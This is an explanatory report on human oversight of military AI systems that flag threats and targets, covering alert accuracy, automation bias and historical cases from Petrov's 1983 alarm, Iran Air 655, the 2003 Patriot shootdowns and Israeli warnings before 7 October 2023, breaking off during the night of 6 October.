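# Human oversight of military AI that flags threats and targets

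## How a machine alert becomes a military decision

Armed forces collect more imagery, radar data, intercepted communications and intelligence reports than their staffs can examine. Many now use software that searches this material, flags possible threats or targets, and passes them to people who decide what to do. Policy writers call this an AI decision-support system (AI-DSS), meaning software that analyses data and gives people alerts, target nominations or options but does not itself apply force. An alert is any machine output meant to prompt a person to look at, check or act on something. Examples include a warning of an incoming missile, a box around a vehicle in drone video, and a name on a list of suspected fighters.

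According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), computer systems have supported military decisions since the 1970s, and the early ones used intricate decision trees to which designers gradually added expert knowledge. Machine learning systems instead derive their rules from examples, a change Arthur Holland Michel describes in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). A conventional program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed always gives the same answer for the same figures. A machine learning system labels an object a missile because it resembles the objects marked "missile" in its training data. Such a system can handle problems whose rules nobody could write down, but it is harder to predict, and its users may be unable to tell why it produced a particular output.

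Several armed forces have used these systems in war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) lists Israel's Gospel and Lavender in Gaza, Ukraine's Delta, and the Maven Smart System. Maven, built by Palantir, shows US forces combined sensor data, AI detections and strike options. US Central Command reportedly used it extensively in the 2026 war against Iran.

### Systems that advise and systems that strike

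Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and applies force to targets without further human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that such weapons need not contain any AI, and that some writers count landmines among them. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by an AI-enabled decision support system does harm only if a person accepts and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the safety of advisory systems depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output.

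The same equipment can fall on either side of this line, depending on its settings. The US Patriot air-defence system detects and selects targets, then either waits for an operator to decide whether to engage (manual mode) or engages by itself (auto-fire mode).

A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each strike before it goes ahead, and a human on the loop if it acts unless a supervising person stops it. The difference matters when that person is tired, absent or overloaded, because a system with a human on the loop fires if the person does nothing. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design for Brazil's armed forces that puts a human in the loop. A person must approve every recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems before it takes effect.

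Human approval does not guarantee a good decision. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) argues that the phrase "human in the loop" "engenders a false sense of security" and that human control sometimes makes matters worse. Kahn's example is F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can. But a catapult launch obeys physical laws and crews repeat it constantly, whereas target identification often involves guesses about what people are doing and why. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes the same distinction, stating that there are no accurate models or directly observed data for predicting human interactions.

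### The path of one alert

Suppose a drone watching a road records a vehicle stopping under trees beside a walled compound. A database may list the compound's location, its use and the date someone last checked. Either the footage or the database entry can be wrong before any model runs. Weather degrades images, analysts make typing errors, and an adversary may plant false signals. Even a correct position has a margin of error. Early in the Iraq War, the GPS coordinates that US forces often used for strikes were accurate only to within 100 metres, according to a Human Rights Watch investigation that Holland Michel cites.

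A detection model then searches the video. It may look for signatures that match a known type of target, or for anything that departs from a baseline of normal activity. It produces a label and a score, such as "battle tank, 85%". The score expresses how closely the object matches patterns in earlier data, and Holland Michel calls such scores "an imperfect metric" of whether the label is true in a given case. Labelling something a threat also involves interpretation, because sensors can measure size, shape and speed but not hostility. The system has found characteristics that went with previous threats. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the legal scholar Anna Rosalie Greipl gives the example of a disabled civilian whom a gait-recognition system may mark as dangerous because the training data did not include their way of walking.

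The software may next fuse the detection with other information, such as a radar track or an intercepted call. Fusion can identify an object that a single sensor cannot, as when radar picks up an unfamiliar shape on a road and a camera shows that it is a truck. It also combines the errors from every source.

The software sends an alert only if the detection's score reaches a set minimum, called the threshold. Some remote sensors save bandwidth by transmitting only the parts of their feed in which the detector has found something. The operator never sees the rest, and so cannot notice a vehicle that the detector missed there.

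The operator may see an image, a symbol on a map or a place in a ranking. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch a typical case. Analysts receive a ranked target list in which each entry carries a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the likely harm to civilians and civilian property. Before any strike, intelligence staff should carry out target vetting, a check that the information behind a proposed target is accurate. In the sketch, an analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, and the system pairs aircraft with munitions. When news arrives that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only the aircraft already overhead. The one available munition has a larger blast radius, so the commander and a military lawyer must weigh the risk that the target escapes against the greater danger to civilians.

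If the commander approves, a crew fires, and analysts then assess the damage. These steps are part of the targeting cycle, which runs from finding a possible target, through checking and approving it, to striking it and assessing the result. Blanchard and Bruun condense published doctrines into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, executing the mission, and assessment. The phases overlap, and later ones can lead back to earlier ones. An autonomous weapon works only in the execution phase, while an AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) can in principle contribute to all four, so an alert may come seconds or weeks before a strike.

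The software influences a decision before the commander looks at the case, because its ranking determines which of many possible targets anyone examines. Rosen and Anderson-Samways therefore reject the presumption that a system preserves human judgment merely because it leaves the final step to a person. Treaty law addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and Greipl observes that an output can affect how those people categorise a person even if it never states that person's legal status. The software's influence grows when one system's output feeds into another. Holland Michel describes a chain in which one program identifies a threat, another plans a response and another selects the weapon, leaving a person only to approve or refuse the result. An early error can then pass through the whole chain with few people in a position to catch it.

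### Five conditions for an alert to change an outcome

For an alert to make a difference for the better, five things have to hold:

1. The underlying record is correct.
2. The system detects the thing.
3. The alert reaches the person who decides.
4. That person weighs it correctly.
5. There is time and means to act.

The list is a way to organize cases, not an established theory, and one failure can involve several conditions. It applies to both warnings and strikes. A useful warning lets defenders stop an attack or take cover. For strikes, a good outcome may be that a commander hits a lawful target or that someone rejects a mistaken nomination in time.

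A better detector directly improves only detection. Suppose each of the five conditions holds in 90% of cases, independently of the others. All five then hold together in about 59% of cases (0.9⁵), and raising the detection rate to 99% increases that to only about 65%. A detector that raises fewer false alarms also helps indirectly by leaving people more time for each alert, but one that finds more can give them more to review.

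Missing or outdated records can cause errors even when the rest of the system works. In 2015 a US aircraft attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The US military had a list of non-military sites it was not to strike, but operators failed to load it into the aircraft's guidance system. Holland Michel, drawing on the official investigation, says this contributed to the hospital being misidentified as a Taliban compound. Sharper image recognition would not have supplied the missing list. Similarly, a detector can correctly locate a building while the database entry on who uses it is years out of date.

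Detection accuracy can fall sharply when conditions change, sometimes because of small differences in how a sensor collects data. Holland Michel cites a 2021 Defense One report on a US Air Force targeting algorithm that was supposed to succeed 90% of the time but actually succeeded about 25% of the time.

A correct detection may stay in an analyst's queue, or reach the commander in a form that hides important information. Holland Michel lists the interface as a separate source of error because a user can draw the wrong conclusion from the display even when the data and the model are both correct.

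### How often an alert is right

Someone weighing an alert needs to know how often alerts of that kind are correct. The share of alerts that are correct is called the positive predictive value. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all observed objects or events that really are threats or targets. A false alarm is an alert about something that is not a threat or a lawful target, and a miss is a real threat or target that triggers no alert.

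Take 100,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. The base rate is 0.1%. A detector catches 90% of the real targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It therefore gives 90 true alerts and misses 10 targets. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900 objects, which makes 999 false alerts. Of the 1,089 alerts in total, 90 are correct, or about 8%. In general:

positive predictive value = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ [(detection rate × base rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))]

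This detector classifies 98,991 of the 100,000 objects correctly, so a manufacturer could truthfully call it 99% accurate even though more than nine in ten of its alerts would be wrong. If it detected every real target, only about 9% of its alerts would be correct, because there would be 100 true alerts and still 999 false ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share of correct alerts to about 47%. The share also depends on where the detector is used. In an area where one object in ten is a real target, about 91% of the original detector's alerts would be correct. Results from a battlefield dense with armour are therefore a poor guide to how reliable its alerts would be in a city where nearly every vehicle is civilian.

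A second check can raise the share of correct alerts almost as far. Suppose that another source examines the 1,089 alerts with the same detection and false-alarm rates, and that its errors are independent of the first source's. It confirms 81 of the 90 true alerts and only about 10 of the 999 false ones, so 89% of the remaining alerts are correct, but nine more targets are missed. The calculation fails if the two sources share a weakness, such as two analysts consulting the same outdated database.

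Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row below is the example just given, and the other two rows use invented rates for a lower and a higher threshold on the same detector.

| Threshold | Real targets flagged | Real targets missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 98%, wrongly flags 5%) | 98 | 2 | 4,995 | 2% |
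| Middle (catches 90%, wrongly flags 1%) | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8% |
| High (catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 60 | 40 | about 100 | 38% |

Which row is best depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. A crew defending a base against missiles may accept many false alarms to avoid a single miss, if an alarm only sends people to shelter. But if an alert may lead to a strike on a house, a false one can kill the people inside. CSET advises commanders to prepare their forces to adapt software settings as conditions and risk tolerance change. Holland Michel describes tools that could adjust the threshold automatically, based on the time of day or how close friendly forces are. Users would then need to know that the same symbol on the screen could stand for stronger evidence at noon than at midnight.

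### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues separate two forms. An error of commission is following a wrong output, as when an analyst approves one of the 999 false alerts. A person makes an error of omission by failing to act because no alert came, for example by ignoring a tank plainly visible in the video because the software has not marked it.

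Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, distrusting or rejecting a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead to civilian deaths as well as missed military opportunities. Holland Michel imagines an operator who dismisses a correct warning that civilians may be near a planned strike, because the system's earlier warnings about people in the area were wrong.

Both definitions depend on how much trust the system's accuracy warrants, which is hard to judge, as the base-rate example shows. When 8% of alerts are correct, it is reasonable to doubt any single alert, but dismissing all of them would discard 90 real detections. To tell correct alerts from false ones, the reviewer needs evidence beyond the score. The Brazilian proposal would have the system show the chain of evidence behind each threat estimate, traceable to the data sources. This should help, but Holland Michel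 warns that dense information about uncertainty can overload a busy decision-maker, while a simplified explanation may leave out what matters. Training may also help, since the West Point cadets whom Kahn and colleagues tested showed better-calibrated trust than comparable members of the public.

Even a correct alert can lead to a wrong decision. A system may correctly identify someone as an enemy soldier, but the law protects that soldier from attack if they are wounded or have surrendered.

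### Time and means to act

How long a person can spend on each alert follows from simple arithmetic:

seconds per alert = reviewers × 3,600 ÷ alerts per hour

Ten reviewers who share 600 alerts an hour have 10 × 3,600 ÷ 600 = 60 seconds for each. In that minute a reviewer has to look at the image, read the supporting record and compare the two. Sixty seconds is an upper limit, available only if alerts arrive evenly, reviewers do nothing else and one person's check is enough. If two people must examine every alert, the time falls to 30 seconds. Giving each alert five minutes of one person's attention would take 50 reviewers.

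The threshold also affects how long reviewers have for each alert. If the 100,000 objects in the example pass the sensors in one hour, ten reviewers have about 225 seconds per alert at the high setting, 33 seconds at the middle one and 7 seconds at the low one. The low setting catches eight more targets than the middle setting, but leaves reviewers almost no time to distinguish targets from the 4,995 false alerts.

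Armed forces buy these systems largely for speed. Holland Michel reports some estimates that target search and analysis could take minutes instead of hours, or seconds instead of minutes. Commanders can use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets. In its observations on his study, the ICRC asks armed forces to preserve time for deliberation, and notes that slowing the tempo, which soldiers call "tactical patience", is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties. A missile defence crew cannot slow down in this way because it must act before the missile arrives.

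Having more time helps only if people can act in it. A warning of an approaching drone saves nobody if the base has no interceptor, no shelter and no way to pass the alarm on. If a reviewer discovers a mistake after the commander has approved a strike, stopping the strike requires a working link to the crew and a weapon that can still be diverted.

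## Three earlier warning systems: Soviet missile warning, Aegis and Patriot

Investigators have closely examined a few crises in which military crews relied on older warning systems. In 1983 Soviet satellites signalled an American missile attack, and the duty officer correctly judged the alarm false. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner although its Aegis combat system had tracked the aircraft correctly. In 2003 Patriot air-defence batteries classified two friendly aircraft as enemy missiles and shot them down.

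None of these systems used machine learning, so the incidents are little evidence of how trained models fail. They are better evidence of how people decide, in minutes or less, whether to believe a system's output.

### The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm sounded at Serpukhov-15, a closed installation south of Moscow where Soviet officers monitored early-warning satellites. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command. In The Washington Post's *I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut* (1999), he described a pulsating red button and the flashing word "Start". The system showed one missile launch from the United States, then four more. The stakes were high because the Soviet Union at its peak kept thousands of warheads ready for use at short notice (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*).

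Soviet early warning had two main parts, a network of ground radars and a set of satellites, some of them on highly elongated orbits (Podvig, 2002, *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*). The satellites were designed to detect the hot exhaust of a rising rocket, and they viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that the exhaust would stand out against dark space. On the night of the false alarm, sunlight reflected off cloud tops and produced a sensor signal that resembled a launch. A computer program was supposed to filter out such reflections but failed, according to RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster.

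Petrov gave several reasons for calling the alarm false. He expected an American nuclear first strike to be large enough to cripple the Soviet Union, so an attack with only five missiles made no sense to him. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and the ground radars had detected no missiles.

Only the radars could check the satellite warning with a separate sensor, and they could not do so immediately. A radar on Soviet territory cannot see a missile until it climbs above the horizon, and Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* puts that moment some minutes after the satellite warning. Until then the radar screens would have been empty whether or not missiles were coming. Petrov's first judgment therefore rested mainly on a guess about American strategy and on his doubts about the equipment. He told the BBC in 2013 that he had never been certain, and put the odds at about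 even.

The false alarm is well supported, since General Yury Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, described it publicly in the 1990s. Petrov's reasoning is less well supported. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, the RFE/RL account and Sweeney's *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (2022) all draw on what he told The Washington Post about sixteen years after the event, so they do not corroborate one another.

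The evidence is weaker still for the popular claim that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. RFE/RL states that he had orders to pass the warning up the chain of command and did not do so. But Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013), a blog post and therefore a weak source, reports that an automated alert had already gone to the general staff. If that is right, Petrov supplied the human assessment that the alarm was false rather than withholding the alarm itself. Russia's mission to the United Nations argued in 2006 that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have decided on a nuclear strike from a single source of data. The mission had an interest in presenting the system as safe, and nobody can test how Soviet leaders would have reacted if Petrov had endorsed the warning.

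American crews had faced false alarms a few years earlier, but those came from the computers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, according to documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. On 9 November 1979 a computer test produced a warning of a Soviet strike, and in 1980 worn-out chips produced more false warnings. The sensors had detected nothing, so officers could identify the warnings as false by checking the satellite and radar data.

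Still, the false warnings set off alert measures by US bomber and missile forces and by the emergency airborne command post. Soviet leaders complained to Washington of the "extreme danger". According to the National Security Archive, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable, but that "human safeguards" would keep them from getting out of control. Those safeguards prevented a launch but not the alert measures, and an adversary who sees bombers preparing for take-off cannot know that a faulty chip is the cause.

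*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) raises the same difficulty about proposals to use AI in nuclear early warning. A missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, and supporters hope that faster processing would leave leaders more of that time. The paper argues that people must still verify every warning, because retaliating against a single false alarm would be catastrophic. If the software saves two minutes and verification takes three, leaders have one minute less. Verification takes longer when the detector's reasoning is hard to follow.

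### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. About seven minutes later, the ship shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

Aegis links a long-range radar to computers, displays and weapons. Its tapes recorded the radar tracks and many of the operators' button presses, so investigators could compare the measurements with what crew members had reported and remembered. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, and the comments of two superiors: General George Crist, head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs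 of Staff. The times below are Iranian local time, and the distances are nautical miles from the ship.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles; transponder code 6760 | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 44 miles; 2,500 feet, climbing | The identification supervisor has looked at the airline timetable |
| 10:20 | 34 miles; 6,160 feet; still only code 6760 | The supervisor announces a military code linked to F-14 fighters; the large display now shows "F-14" |
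| 10:21 | 29 miles; 7,000 feet | The ship tells its headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; one officer calls out that it may be a commercial flight |
| 10:22 | 20 miles; 10,000 feet, climbing | Captain Will Rogers holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 miles; 11,230 feet, climbing | By the end of this minute Rogers is hearing that the aircraft is descending and speeding up |
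| 10:24 | 10 miles; 12,950 feet; 385 knots | The ship fires; its later report gives 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots |

The F-14 label came from misused equipment. A warship can send a radio signal to an aircraft's transponder, which answers with a code. Flight 655 answered throughout in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use. The identification supervisor saw a reply in Mode II, a military mode, and attributed it to the airliner.

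According to Fogarty, the supervisor had selected the airliner's track as it left the airport, then left his receiver set to accept replies from that spot. The setting did not follow the track automatically, so it stayed over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a reply to the ship from a military aircraft parked there. Aegis never linked the military code to the airliner in its own track data.

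Fogarty could not fully explain the altitude error. The false reports came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who called out updates over the ship's voice circuit while his screen showed the aircraft climbing. He may have misread the screen, or read out decreasing distances that listeners mistook for altitudes. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. Several crew members also misremembered the altitude as 7,800 feet, a height the airliner passed through 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell into the sea.

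The large screens in front of Rogers could not display altitude in real time. The correct altitude was available on a small readout, which he normally left to his operators. His main air-defence adviser had a readout directly in front of him but did not check it. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," the adviser testified, meaning crewmates he knew to be reliable.

Rogers had moved this officer, his best in air defence, to the seat beside him, and a less experienced man had taken over the coordinator's post. Crist concluded that the change removed a second check on the reports. Rogers was absorbed in the gun battle. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to aim the other had thrown books and equipment to the floor.

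Several ambiguous facts seemed to support the F-14 label. The airliner had left 27 minutes late, so it matched no flight on the timetable. It was about three miles from the centre of its air corridor, though the corridor was 20 miles wide. It also did not answer radio warnings, which Crowe considered a serious sign of danger. Fogarty, however, thought the pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency because he was busy climbing and talking to two control centres. The warnings also left out the airliner's transponder code, which would have told the pilot that the ship was addressing him.

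The crew's experience also gave them reason to expect a military aircraft. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the Gulf had issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military planes and only two to airliners. Most of the traffic was civilian, however, with more than 1,000 commercial flights using Gulf airspace every week.

Crowe and Crist disagreed over how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought that, without the F-14 report, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have treated it the same way. He estimated that only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first false report of descent and the decision to fire, and doubted that the report was decisive. Crist wrote that the adviser had been passing on false reports for the final minute and 40 seconds, and that the last one "may have been pivotal". Fogarty thought that Rogers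 might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from Aegis.

The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft, saw it at 11,000 feet and judged that it was not a threat. Two of his crew had identified it as a civilian flight, although the officer they told did not remember hearing them. A crew could therefore read the track correctly. But Sides was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading for it, so its captain might not have reached the same judgment in Rogers's position.

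The Navy was also investigating itself, and it had neither the airliner's flight recorder nor any Iranian testimony. The Los Angeles Times' *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster* reported that the Pentagon had already backed away from its claim that the airliner was as much as five miles outside its corridor. It also reported an Aegis equipment fault that sailors had repaired on 6 June, though Fogarty found the system working well on the day of the shootdown. Vincennes radioed the aircraft that the ship was in international waters, but ADST, which collects American diplomats' recollections, places it in Iranian territorial waters. That dispute bears more on who was responsible for the encounter than on the altitude data, which Sides's testimony supported.

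### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot's task in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general air-defence role, but its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, eight successful and one probably successful. It also examined three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, Patriots shot down coalition aircraft, killing three aircrew in total. In the third, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the pilot's aircraft.

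The first aircraft lost was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile. According to the British board of inquiry, the criteria were broad enough to fit many kinds of missile, and the descending jet met them. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They checked for a friendly identification signal and received none, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They also lacked the codes for another mode that might have identified it. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats and included little on spotting false alarms. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew had to reach headquarters through a neighbouring unit.

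On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the operators had kept their launchers on standby to prevent an automatic launch. When they were ordered to make the launchers ready, Patriot was still in automatic mode and fired without a further command. By Scharre's account, the person who readied the launchers triggered the launch without deciding to shoot at the aircraft.

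The Defense Science Board found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft, called Mode IV, "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The panel was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Commanders also assumed that Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft routinely shared data, but the links were weak and a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

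The panel's third criticism was about how people and software worked together. Patriot ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust it. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, when a crew would have no time to examine each track. But in Iraq, there were nine missiles and some 41,000 coalition sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. The panel estimated that the 60 Patriot batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Even one error per million observations would have endangered several crews.

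The Board recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. SpaceNews summed up the finding as too much autonomy. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the US Army after the shootdowns, agreed only in part. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he argued that people are bad at watching an automated system through long uneventful periods and then intervening at the right moment. He criticised the Army for automating tasks without working out what this would demand of operators, and for drilling crews in routines that did not teach them to question the software. He argued that the system is still automatic in practice if the crew has the power to intervene but is poorly trained.

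### Crew practice on Aegis and Patriot

Rogers had to turn a key before Vincennes could fire, so the ship had a human in the loop. However, he managed the flow of information through what the Navy calls command by negation, in which subordinates act on their own authority unless the captain objects. This left him free to fight the gunboats, but it meant he relied on his officers to identify the aircraft instead of working it out himself.

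On Vincennes, officers trusted colleagues whose reports contradicted the computer, so advice to "trust the computer" could have saved Flight 655. The same advice would not have helped the Tornado, because the Patriot crew had been taught to trust the software, and the software had made the classification. Aegis did not make an equivalent judgment. Crowe noted that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify an aircraft's type, and people still had to do that.

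More than a dozen people in the Vincennes control room handled parts of the information, and so many used the same voice circuit that communication became difficult, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had few outside sources to consult. More people do not necessarily provide more checks. Three other members of the Vincennes crew supported the report of a descent, but Crowe was unsure whether they had reached that view independently.

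The Navy and the Army had both rehearsed attacks more thoroughly than ordinary traffic. Vincennes had left for the Gulf at short notice and skipped two of the usual exercises for that region. Fogarty recommended that future exercises include drones flying like airliners close to simulated attackers, so that crews could practise holding fire. He also asked for altitude on the large screens and for research on stress in control rooms. Officials announced display changes and psychological testing for Aegis operators but no disciplinary action, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Navy later funded a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Fifteen years after the Vincennes shootdown, the Army's Patriot crews still lacked enough practice with false alarms.

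### Whether the person is a safeguard

Petrov's decision is the usual example in favour of human control. It shows that a person can reject a wrong alert for reasons that are not built into the software. The satellite system had no rule for judging whether an attack with five missiles was plausible. The Vincennes case complicates that argument because people introduced the errors, and a rule against firing on a climbing aircraft with a civilian code would have spared the airliner. Crowe objected to such a rule because an attacker could also send a civilian code, as Iranian aircraft had been known to do.

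Circumstances as well as character contributed to the difference in outcome. Petrov could wait because his job was only to assess the satellite warning, which radar would soon confirm or refute. Rogers faced an aircraft closing at five to six miles a minute, and he believed that each mile brought his ship nearer to the range of its missiles. He had known of the possible threat for about four minutes, but Crist thought that he really had less than a minute to decide. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about the same time to decide. Crowe argued that nobody could double-check every report in such conditions. That is reasonable in general, but the most important check on Vincennes required only a glance at a number on a nearby screen.

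Famous incidents are also a selected sample. People remember Petrov because he was right and the alternative was terrible, and they remember the shootdowns because people died. The many alarms that crews correctly dismissed within seconds rarely appear in histories. The 150 challenges before the loss of Flight 655 give some idea of this larger record, though most concerned military aircraft.

The sample can mislead in the other direction, because someone who studied only Petrov and Vincennes might conclude that hesitation is always the safer choice. In May 1987 the frigate USS Stark did not fire at an approaching Iraqi aircraft, which mistakenly hit the ship with missiles and killed 37 sailors. Fogarty listed the Stark attack among the influences on Rogers.

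Measuring how well people work as a safeguard requires knowing how often crews received wrong alerts, how often they rejected them, and how often they rejected correct ones. The 41,000 sorties over Iraq do not provide those figures, because the Board's public summary does not give the number of friendly aircraft that Patriot misclassified without firing. If it misclassified only the two it shot down, its crews caught none of the errors, but if it misclassified 200, they may have caught 99%. Amoroso and colleagues fairly describe friendly-fire episodes as "anecdotal evidence" of automation bias. In controlled experiments, researchers can count rejected alerts as well as accepted ones, though the participants are not defending a real ship.

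## Attacks that warnings did not stop: Israel in October 2023 and Kuwait in March 2026

The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries fired at aircraft that posed no threat. Defenders can also fail to prepare for a real attack, as happened in southern Israel on 7 October 2023 and at a port in Kuwait on 1 March 2026. Israeli intelligence had the attackers' plan and saw signs of preparation hours before the assault, but commanders explained them away. In Kuwait, radar did not detect the drone that killed six American soldiers, so no alarm sounded.

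The main evidence on the Israeli case comes from the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), which investigated itself and published its core findings in February 2025. In November 2025, a panel led by a retired general, Sami Turgeman, released a review that drew on 25 inquiries and 80 interviews, according to the journalist Yaakov Lappin. The panel gave five of the earlier inquiries a failing "red" rating, including the one into the night before the attack, Ynetnews reported. Israel still had no independent state commission of inquiry on the attack's third anniversary (Helm, 2026, *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*).

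### What Israeli intelligence knew beforehand

More than a year before the attack, the IDF obtained a 40-page Hamas plan for a mass invasion from Gaza and code-named it Jericho Wall. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) describes the plan from press reports. Hamas would strike on a Jewish holiday or a sabbath, use drones to knock out cameras and communications, and then attack military bases and kibbutzim. The assault on 7 October, which was both a Saturday and a holiday, followed the plan almost exactly.

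Several other warnings pointed the same way:

| Warning | Who received it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Jericho Wall, 2022 | Heads of military intelligence and of Southern Command, which covers Gaza | Judged Hamas incapable of it |
| Border observers' reports of Hamas drills, weeks before the attack | Their superiors | Left them out of wider assessments |
| Warnings from "V", an analyst in the eavesdropping Unit 8200, from July 2023 | Senior intelligence officers, including the Gaza Division's | One lieutenant colonel replied that it sounded "imaginary" |
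| A human source's tip of an attack in the week after Yom Kippur | Managers at Shin Bet, the domestic security service | Waited for confirmation and did not pass it up |

The observers' evidence was independent of V's. The observers watched Hamas fighters practise attacks on replica kibbutzim and a replica tank, fly drones along the fence daily and bring maps closer to it each week. V worked from intercepted communications, which showed battalions of the Nukhba, Hamas's elite force, training twice a week to seize Israeli communities. In October 2026 the IDF's new chief, Eyal Zamir, gave V a certificate and praised her "intellectual courage", according to JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026).

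Senior officers did see the 2022 version of Hamas's Jericho Wall plan, but they did not know about the earlier versions. *We failed to understand Hamas*, an article in the partisan Palestinian outlet Felesteen, relays a report by the Israeli broadcaster Kan on the preliminary findings of a separate inquiry into the document. Israel had been receiving intelligence about such a plan since 2016 or 2017, and Hamas updated it in 2019. Unaware of this, the officers treated the 2022 version as a new idea, when Hamas had been developing it for at least five years.

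Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* reports that Lieutenant General Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff on 7 October, first heard of Jericho Wall two weeks into the war, although he had previously led both military intelligence and Southern Command. Zitun also describes a meeting in July 2022 at which Yaron Finkelman, then head of the IDF's Operations Division, ordered preparations based on the plan, but no action followed. Finkelman had concluded that Hamas could achieve surprise only if it disguised its preparations as an exercise or if Israel thought they were prompted by fear of an Israeli attack. By October 2023 he was head of Southern Command, and he reportedly accepted both explanations in the hours before the invasion.

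### The night of 6 October

*The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7* (Ilnai, 2026) reports that Shin Bet had secretly planted Israeli SIM cards in Gaza as a safeguard against the Nukhba. Switching on one of these cards set off a kind of alarm. At about 9 p.m. on 6 October, Finkelman and the Gaza Division's intelligence officer learned that Hamas was activating the cards. According to an hour-by-hour timeline in The Jerusalem Post, intelligence officials reassured commanders that this had happened many times before. By midnight Finkelman was considering three explanations: a drill, some minor hostile move, or a raid by a few dozen fighters at most. He scheduled a fuller discussion for 10 a.m., then moved it up to 3 a.m.

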